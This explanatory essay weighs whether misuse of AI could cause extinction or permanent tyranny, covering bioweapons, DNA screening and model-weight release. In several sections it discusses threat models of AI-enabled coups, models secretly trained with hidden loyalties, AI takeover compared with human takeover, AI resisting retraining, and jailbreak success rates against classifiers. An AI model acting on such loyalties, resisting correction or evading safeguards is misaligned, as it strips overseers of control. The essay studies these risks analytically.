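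Attackers who believe a vaccine will protect them may be wrong, since a vaccine that works in a trial may work less well in an epidemic. The RISE plotters needed to survive their own weapon, and so did the robotics company in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario. AI that speeds up vaccine development should save many lives in natural outbreaks, but it could also make more attackers confident that they would survive their own attack.

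### Why none of these cases came near extinction

| Case | What limited the harm | What would have to differ to threaten everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris worm, Stuxnet, NotPetya | They damaged machines and data, which people could repair or replace | The worm would have to set off something that kills people directly |
| Castle Bravo | One bomb exploded once | Thousands of bombs would have to explode, and even then some people would probably survive |
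| Myxomatosis | It didn't infect humans, and some rabbits survived it | A human disease would have to be as deadly and leave no survivors |
| 1977 flu | It was mild, and many older people were already immune | It would have to be far deadlier, with almost nobody immune |

Myxomatosis is the most worrying of these cases because it at first killed nearly every rabbit it infected and still spread across continents. Kerr and colleagues report that the number of rabbits in Britain fell by 99 per cent. Yet the species survived there. Rabbits that caught a slightly milder strain lived longer and had more time to pass it on, so milder strains replaced the deadliest one. The few rabbits with some natural resistance survived and bred. Location also protected some rabbits. People tried to establish the disease on the Welsh island of Skokholm but failed, probably because the rabbits there had no fleas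 to carry it.

Unlike rabbits, people can work out what is killing them and stay apart until they have a vaccine. But they also travel between continents in a day and depend on strangers for food and medicine. Diseases don't always become milder either, so the rabbits' recovery is encouraging but doesn't guarantee that people would recover.

An attacker who meant to kill a thousand people would have to overshoot by a factor of eight million to kill everyone. No bomb has ever exceeded its makers' expectations by anywhere near that much. On paper, a disease that started with a thousand victims and doubled that number in each round of infection would kill everyone in 23 rounds. In practice, immunity, distance and medicine would probably stop it first, but the attacker's intentions would no longer affect where it stopped.

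## Lasting harm from rulers who want to survive

A ruler with an obedient AI could stay in control, kill hardly anyone and still do permanent damage, whereas someone who releases a disease may have no control over how many people it kills. People who want to rule are therefore the hardest case for premise 5, that harm short of extinction is much less bad than extinction. They fit premise 1 well, but a ruler who needs subjects doesn't need them to be free or happy. If AI made the ruler's power permanent, that would be an existential catastrophe even though billions of people would survive.

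### Why a tyranny might no longer end

Past tyrants depended on many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 citizens, and the regime collapsed that year anyway. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, understand all the messages it found and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

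Rulers who have found their opponents still need people to arrest or shoot them, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Amodei imagines a swarm of millions of armed drones that could follow every citizen. He also worries about propaganda from AI companions that get to know people over years and gradually change their opinions, until few would want to rebel. No government has tools this powerful today, but 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* gives further reasons to think advanced AI would make a tyranny hard to reverse.

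| What has limited tyrants | How AI could weaken it |
| --- | --- |
| Police and informers can't watch everyone | AI can read and listen to far more than people can |
| Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd | Obedient machines would fire |
| Workers can strike | Machines would carry on working |
| Rulers die | An AI could preserve a dead ruler's values and go on enforcing them |
| Other countries compete with them | A single world power would have no rivals |

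Governments also have a selfish reason to look after their people, because healthy, educated workers pay more tax. 80,000 Hours points out that this reason would disappear if AI companies provided nearly all of a government's revenue. That weakens premise 1 as well. A ruler who needs no workers or soldiers may still want to be obeyed and admired, but a few thousand people would be enough for that.

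### How a small group could take over

Amodei fears the misuse of AI to seize power more than its misuse for destruction. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, which already runs a high-tech surveillance state, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He has an interest in this ranking, because his company competes with Chinese ones and supplies American defence and intelligence agencies. But he includes his own industry, and his worry about democracies applies to them in general. Their safeguards against tyranny partly depend on how many people would have to cooperate with it, and a drone army might need only a handful of people.

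In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined this danger in *AI-enabled coups*. Their concern is that a small group could use AI in place of the many supporters a coup has always needed. 80,000 Hours describes three ways for such a group to get control of a country's military AI:

- The army trains its systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, so the head of state can order them to stage a coup.
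- Someone at an AI company secretly makes a model loyal to themselves. The model helps to build later models and passes the loyalty on, until the army buys one.
- A company or country that is far ahead in hacking breaks into many military systems at once, and disables them or uses them itself.

A few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. But taking over one government is much less than ruling the world, and most powerful people have good reason to stop anyone from ruling the world, because they would lose by it.

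Plotters might also fear that the AI would turn on them. In the forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a human coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the coup, and they couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. This risk might deter cautious plotters, but if reckless ones went ahead, they could lose control of the AI.

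There may be no coup, and so no obvious moment for people to protest. Qureshi summarises Hadshar's view that elections, laws and the right to strike could all formally continue while losing most of their effect on an elite that no longer needs anyone's help.

### From ten years to for ever

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that the next tyranny might not end or change, as every past one has. Past rulers lost control of the future because they died, their successors had other ideas, and new inventions and foreign rivals upset their plans. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these obstacles.

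A world government that wanted to enforce a constitution indefinitely could train an AI that understands the constitution and whose only goal is to enforce it, put that AI in charge of the police and army, and store copies in many places. As the AI learned and changed, the government could reload the original and ask it whether the newer version was still faithful. MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what they meant. A dictator might instead fill every important post with copies of an AI that imitated the dictator's personality. If the regime could also design its citizens' preferences, it wouldn't need to watch them, because none of them would want to rebel.

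A regime doesn't need all this technology on its first day. MacAskill describes a government that can expect to hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. It requires the risk of losing power per decade to keep falling, as some invented figures show. If the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in every decade, its chance of lasting 310 years is about 4 per cent. If the chance of losing power is instead 10 per cent over the first 10 years, 5 per cent over the next 20, 2.5 per cent over the next 40, and keeps halving as each period doubles, the government has an 82 per cent chance of lasting 310 years and an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever, so nearly all the chance to stop it comes early.

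*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the longer term AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they rule by threatening people and can't threaten an AI into confessing or complying, and because more of their citizens will be out of work and angry. The first point is good if AI is hard to control, but it doesn't apply to an obedient AI. The second is weaker than it would have been in the past, because angry citizens have less power when nobody needs their labour.

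The economist Robin Hanson objects on different grounds in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, arguing that even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time wouldn't last for ever, because it would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years. That may be true, but it would be little comfort to anyone living under the regime.

### Davidson's case against human rulers

Davidson compares two disasters in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. In one, a person or small group uses AI to take over the world. In the other, AI takes over for itself. His argument has five main steps:

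1. People fall well short of their own moral standards. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for selfishness when they could get away with it, and everyday life still often does.
2. Companies train AIs to be helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them much more closely than anyone watches a person. Davidson thinks today's models are already nicer than people, so he expects a typical future AI to have better values than a typical human.
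3. But a typical AI wouldn't take over. If one did, its training must have failed, at least in part.
4. The part that failed may be the training to accept human control. The AI's other values could still be fairly good.
5. A typical person wouldn't take over either. Someone who did would probably be unusually self-obsessed, callous or manipulative. They might also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely for an AI.

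To illustrate the third and fourth steps, suppose we score the values of people and AIs from 0 to 100. Nine people in ten score 50 and the tenth scores 20, for an average of 47. Nine AIs in ten score 80 and the tenth scores 0, for an average of 72. If only those who score below 30 would seize power, a human ruler would score 20 and an AI ruler 0. We should then prefer the human ruler, even though AIs have better values on average. But if AIs seize power only because they never learned to accept control, regardless of their other values, AI rulers would average 72. Davidson's view is in between, since he thinks a takeover would be moderate evidence that the AI's values were bad.

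He adds that an AI clever enough to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could ask an AI for advice. Overall, he leans towards thinking that "AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover".

Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. Companies may increasingly train AI on tasks that software can score, such as programming, which would teach it to be efficient and persistent but not kind. Such an AI might use the future for something with almost no value to people. And a human might behave better once securely in control of the world, because they then have less to gain by mistreating anyone.

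### Replies to Davidson

The best reply, part of which Davidson accepts, is that human values vary less than the values AIs might have. Most people like love, friendship, games and pleasure. A dictator probably likes many of these too, so a world they arranged to suit themselves would probably contain some things the rest of us value. We know much less about what a future AI would want, and it might want something that nobody else cares about.

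Davidson expects AI's goals to be ones people would recognise. One commenter in the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputes this, because AIs trained by trial and error have often learned goals quite different from those their trainers intended. Another thinks Davidson is right only if it is easy to give AI good values. That seems correct, so the comparison between human and AI takeover depends on the same open question as premise 6, whether training instils the values it appears to.

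The commenters also argued about whether a human ruler would let people live. One wrote that almost no competent human has extinction as a goal. Another answered that Hitler probably protected his inner circle because he needed their cooperation. If he could have replaced anybody with an AI he liked better, the commenter wrote, he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity.

The first commenter replied that, beyond food and safety, most of what people want is for other people to feel or behave in certain ways, even if that only means cowering. The other commenter thought AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than people, and would suit an uncaring dictator just as well as people would.

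This exchange matters for premise 1 because it describes a ruler who wants to live but doesn't need the rest of us. Past rulers have wanted human admirers, but none of them had a convincing substitute. If the dictator did keep some people alive, they would at least have a chance of a better future, which the first commenter considered an enormous advantage over extinction. The size of that advantage depends on whether MacAskill is right that a regime could eliminate that chance.

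### How many people want others to suffer

Davidson's fifth step and MacAskill's argument both rely on some rulers pursuing cruelty for its own sake. MacAskill thinks people who become global dictators are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative, callous or sadistic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. This is plausible, but psychologists have rarely tested dictators' personalities and have more evidence about other people.

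*Dark Factor of Personality* describes a general disposition behind traits such as these, and questionnaires to measure it that were developed using samples totalling more than 165,000 people. The shortest has 16 statements, which people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One statement, as Bertrams and Krispenz quote it, begins "I would like to make some people suffer" and adds that the speaker would go to hell with them if necessary.

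The largest public collection of responses to the 16-item version covers more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Nearly 17 per cent agreed with the statement about suffering, including about 6.4 per cent who strongly agreed. About 12 per cent disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, and 21 per cent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked received two.

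These percentages are not adjusted to match each country's population. A single statement is also a poor test of sadism. A respondent might take "some people" to mean the man who murdered their sister, want him to suffer, and wish everyone else well. A few people probably answered as a joke, while others may have concealed feelings they were ashamed of. As with the surveys about wanting chaos, far more people agree with such a statement than ever act on it.

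Experiments give slightly more direct evidence of how people behave. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind* reports that 11 per cent of participants felt more pleasure after grinding bugs and 20 per cent after blasting someone with noise. More narcissistic participants were less likely to use the noise, perhaps because nobody had provoked them. If rulers behave the same way, a vain dictator might harm his critics but not his admirers.

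Laws, shame and fear of revenge restrain most people who would like to hurt somebody, and a ruler with permanent power would face none of these. The surveys are therefore a reason not to assume that someone who wants to survive will treat survivors decently, though we can't infer from any of this evidence how likely a world ruler is to be cruel.

### Better or worse than extinction

Some permanent tyrannies would be much better than extinction. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI might create enough wealth for almost everyone to live better than the richest people do today, if the rulers allowed it. Rulers who could never lose power would also have less reason to censor or torture people. Their subjects might have long and pleasant lives but no say in how the world is run.

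Even then, much could go wrong. If the Romans had made their morality permanent, people would still own slaves. *How to make the future better* gives only a small chance that a dictator would develop good moral views and act on them, and adds that the dictator would have nobody to trade with. In a freer world, groups with different values could bargain so that each got more of what it cared about. One commenter replied that a competitive world might disrupt philosophical progress more easily, so sharing power doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

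Other tyrannies might be worse than extinction. Extinction would kill everyone now alive and prevent all future happiness, but it would also prevent all future suffering. If nearly every life under a tyranny contained far more misery than good, most new lives would make the future worse. The tyranny could last for millions of years, and its victims might not be able to die. Its rulers could also create huge numbers of digital minds, which might be able to suffer. Researchers call the risk of suffering on this scale an *s-risk*. People who count happiness as well as suffering, not only negative utilitarians, can consider such a future worse than extinction.

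A future worse than extinction would probably need cruelty or neglect on a huge scale. A dictator who tortured a thousand enemies would be monstrous, but if the other eight billion people lived well, few of us would prefer extinction. One could also reasonably object to ranking any tyranny below extinction, because people in terrible conditions usually still want to live. This objection is strongest when they have some hope of escape.

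### How the verdict depends on what we count

Suppose misuse has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction and a 5 per cent chance of causing a permanent tyranny that kills 1 per cent of people, while misalignment has a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction. These figures are invented, but they favour the self-interest argument, since they make misuse 50 times less likely than misalignment to cause extinction. To compare the value of whole futures, let a free and flourishing future be worth 100 and extinction 0.

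| What we count | Loss from misuse | Loss from misalignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of extinction | 0.1% | 5% |
| Average number of people killed | 12 million | 400 million |
| Value of the future, if the tyranny is comfortable (worth 60) | 2.1 | 5 |
| Value of the future, if the tyranny is bleak (worth 10) | 4.6 | 5 |
| Value of the future, if the tyranny is full of suffering (worth −100) | 10.1 | 5 |

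Someone who counts extinctions or deaths should worry far more about misalignment than misuse. The two might be almost equally worrying, or misuse more so, if we count the value of the whole future, even though the chance of extinction is the same in every row. So premise 5 is fairly safe to assume for a massacre or a collapse that humanity recovers from, but much less safe for a permanent tyranny.

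The last column is based on the assumption that a future run by a misaligned AI would be worthless. If Davidson is right and it would be worth, say, 50, the loss from misalignment falls to 2.5, close to the loss from a comfortable tyranny.

MacAskill also questions whether human extinction would leave the future empty. If we died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, there would be about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Treating both chances as even leaves a 25 per cent chance of emptiness, so if these civilisations were as good as ours, the expected loss from extinction would be 25 units instead of 100. Extinction would then be less bad than even the comfortable tyranny, where the loss is 40. Many people will reject that conclusion because they care about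 humanity itself, and about the eight billion people who would die.

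## Choosing safeguards where motive cannot be relied on

A safeguard that stops a lone attacker may do nothing about a president, who can pass any identity check and may control the AI outright. Someone who doubts the self-interest argument therefore needs to know which premise they doubt before choosing a response. The table matches the main safeguards to four kinds of danger. (A *classifier* here is a small AI system that checks conversations and blocks dangerous ones.)

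| Safeguard | Rare attacker | Leader gambling in a crisis | Harm that spreads too far | Would-be ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals, classifiers, identity checks and DNA screening | Fits best | Little use, since governments have their own weapons and laboratories | Some use, but careless people with good reasons pass the checks | Little use if the ruler controls the AI |
| Shared authority over force, and time to decide | No use against someone acting alone | Fits best | Some use before release, none afterwards | Some use, until the ruler replaces the people who share it |
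| Containment and recovery | Limits the damage | Little use in a nuclear war | Fits best | No use |
| Limits on whom an AI will obey | Some use, if the limits cover ordinary users | Some use, if the AI requires a second approval | Little use | Fits best |

### Keeping dangerous help from rare attackers

Nobody can identify everyone who wants humanity dead, so the practical aim is to stop such people from getting help. Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models contains a few absolute prohibitions, including, Amodei says, one on helping with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. But users can sometimes trick a model into breaking its rules (a *jailbreak*), so Anthropic added classifiers in mid-2025. Some competitors have them too, but when Amodei wrote, nothing prevented a company from dropping its classifiers to save money.

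Using classifiers less would now save less than it once did. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version needed 23.7 per cent more computing power, and its successor needs about 1 per cent more. Amodei gives a higher figure for some models, close to 5 per cent of the cost of running them. The new version wrongly refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, compared with about 0.38 per cent for the old one.

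The first version also reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But if each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance of success, someone who made 50 would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. One forbidden answer is far from enough to build a weapon, so Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks that work on many different questions. Testers attacked the new version 198,000 times and found one serious weakness, but no jailbreak of that kind. The company still says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

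Honest users may bear the larger burden. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed questions on risky subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but it affected almost every question about biology. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, explains that it is hard to be more selective because a question about venom, for example, may be a question about medicine. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company rewrote the classifier's rules in August, biology questions triggered the switch about 85 per cent less often.

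Identity checks, such as those Anthropic requires for Mythos, let a company help a vaccine researcher without giving everyone the same help. They work best against attackers who have no legitimate reason to ask, and probably wouldn't have stopped Bruce Ivins, who worked in biodefence.

An attacker with good advice still needs materials. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes the companies that make DNA to order as gatekeepers, because they can check the sequence and the customer. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. More recently, the biologist Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried to buy fragments of the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic. Amodei reports that 36 of 38 providers filled the order. In *It shouldn’t be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt calls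 this surprisingly easy, even with companies that screen. Fragments are not a working virus. The University of Nebraska Medical Center dates the practices he tested to October 2023, so the count, though strong evidence that voluntary screening was failing then, doesn't measure how well it works now.

The US government issued stricter DNA screening rules on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that they take full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

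The policy doesn't cover private buyers. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. In June, scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that other countries' suppliers may follow American rules to sell to American customers. But the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall warns that there are other routes to a dangerous pathogen and that many older machines remain in use, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on reporting in *Science*.

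In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want 90 per cent of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. Only 5 per cent refused Esvelt's order. Even if 90 per cent pass, an attacker would need to find just one that fails, so the three also want to keep attackers from knowing which providers fail.

### Giving leaders time and someone who can say no

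A leader in a crisis already has weapons, so measures that make weapons harder to acquire, such as DNA screening, would not have helped in the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The best safeguards for such a crisis require more people to agree before weapons are used and give those people more time to think.

Suppose an official would wrongly approve an attack one time in ten. If two officials must agree and they judge independently, the chance of a wrongful attack falls to one in 100. If both believe the same false warning, the chance hardly falls. A second approval therefore helps most when the second person has separate information and can refuse without losing their job. Amodei suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a role in overseeing drone armies.

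In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out full automation, but a president with two minutes to decide may simply approve an AI's confident recommendation. More time would help, as it did on the submarine B-59. A country that waits might lose its weapons to a first strike, though, so governments also need forces that can survive one.

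Leaders who expect to die if they back down may ignore any delay. An offer of safe exile might do more to restrain them than another official with a veto, though it could let a murderer go unpunished.

### Containing what escapes

Identity checks are a poor defence against accidents, because the people who cause them often have good reasons for their work. Limiting how far a mistake can spread makes more sense. Software developers can test programs on isolated networks, restrict what each copy can do and keep backups. Stuxnet's makers took some of these precautions, and their worm caused little damage outside Iran.

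For disease, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers detection, attribution, response and recovery as well as prevention. These measures don't have to be perfect. If each case of a disease causes two more on average, preventing 55 per cent of infections would reduce that to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. Better ventilation and protective equipment work before anyone has identified the disease, while a vaccine can only be developed afterwards.

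Amodei supports all this but expects limited results, because a disease spreads by itself while defending against it requires millions of people to act quickly. The United States is also poorly prepared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the country's biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

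Still, containment has the unusual advantage of protecting people whether an outbreak began with an attacker who wanted to kill everyone, a careless laboratory or a virus from a bat. We can therefore fund it without first settling any argument about motive. It also lowers an attacker's chance of killing everyone, which mattered most in the calculation of risk from rare attackers.

### Limiting whom an AI will obey

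A would-be ruler may need only an AI that follows orders. Amodei thinks even democracies should never use AI for mass surveillance of their own people or for mass propaganda, and should be very cautious about fully autonomous weapons. He also suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware and not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. Anthropic instructs Claude in its constitution not to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks.

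However, such a rule lasts only as long as the people who control the AI's training want it to. A head of state could order engineers to remove it. To prevent this, people who don't answer to the head of state would have to approve any change to a military AI. Outside inspectors would also have to look for secret loyalties that someone planning a coup might build in.

An AI could also resist the retraining, but then nobody could correct it if its own goals turned out to be bad. A safer AI would refuse an unlawful order but let the proper authorities switch it off or retrain it. Who those authorities are then matters a great deal. The self-interest argument affects AI design most directly here, because someone who trusts that argument will want a more obedient AI than someone who fears rulers.

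### When users can remove the safeguards

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers. Some developers publish their models' weights. Users of these *open-weight* models can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model to stop refusing, and so can anyone who steals a model's weights. In either case, the developer can't take the weights back.

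80,000 Hours thinks large companies and governments are more likely than terrorists to control AI that can create new weapons, but that terrorists might get it through open-weight models, theft or jailbreaks. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Refusals and classifiers on closed models may therefore only delay an attacker. DNA screening and containment would still help, whichever model the attacker used.

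### Concentrating access or spreading it

If only a few people can use the most powerful AI, probably none of them will try to kill everyone, but they will have more power over the rest of the population. Giving everyone access removes that advantage, but it also gives the AI to the rare people who would attempt such an attack.

Amodei leans towards concentrating access to AI. He wants to keep advanced chips from China, give democracies a military lead in AI and restrict the most dangerous capabilities. His company sells closed models, so he has a commercial interest in this view, though he also wants outsiders to watch companies like his. Altman and Barak's hope that many good AIs can contain a few bad ones is a reason to spread access. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that open models would stop a few companies from holding all the power, and that large institutions could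 use AI to keep smaller bad actors in check. He had a commercial interest too, since Meta didn't want to depend on a competitor's models. A year later he said Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

Limiting access to vetted users is a compromise. At the rate assumed earlier, about 120 omnicidal people among 1.2 billion users, a group of 100,000 vetted users would include 0.01 omnicidal people on average, even if the vetting did nothing to exclude them. Those users could still be spread across universities, hospitals, courts and opposition parties.

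Users of a hosted model, however, don't control their access to it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that they returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocks over 99 per cent of attempts to use the jailbreak that led to the government's decision. A government that can withdraw a model to protect the public could also withdraw it from its opponents. It couldn't do that with published weights, which is a good reason to publish them if the main fear is abuse by rulers, but it also couldn't cut off a rare attacker, which is a good reason to withhold them if that is the greater fear.

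### A worked choice: whether to release a model's weights

Suppose a company has a model that is much better at biology than any open-weight model. As before, a free and flourishing future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0. All the other figures are invented too:

- Releasing the weights makes research cheaper and brings other benefits worth 0.1.
- It raises the chance that a rare attacker causes extinction by 0.5 percentage points, which costs 0.5.
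- It lowers the chance of a bleak permanent tyranny, worth 10, by 0.2 points, which saves 0.18.

A reader who trusts the whole self-interest argument ignores the second effect, because they don't expect misuse to cause extinction. In this simplified example, they also ignore the third, because they think harm short of extinction matters much less.

| Reader | Effects they count | Net value of releasing | Decision |
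| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusts the whole argument | Benefits | +0.1 | Release |
| Doubts premise 2 (attackers are too few or too weak) | Benefits, attackers | −0.4 | Keep closed |
| Doubts premise 5 (harm short of extinction is much less bad) | Benefits, tyranny | +0.28 | Release |
| Doubts both | Benefits, attackers, tyranny | −0.22 | Keep closed |

A reader who doubts the argument can therefore favour either releasing the weights or withholding them. If releasing the weights lowered the chance of tyranny by 0.5 points instead of 0.2, the last reader would narrowly favour release (+0.05).

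The first reader expects misaligned AI to be the greater danger. Nobody can switch off every copy of a released model, so before releasing it they would also want strong evidence that it has no harmful goals of its own. The second reader would care more about what the model could do for the worst person who downloads it, after that person has removed the safeguards.

Both should also ask what other developers will do. If a competitor is going to release an equally capable model in six months, keeping this one closed prevents only the harm that would happen before then. The company could use those months to give vaccine developers and network defenders a head start. It could also instead release a version trained without the most dangerous biological knowledge, if tests showed that users couldn't easily add it back.
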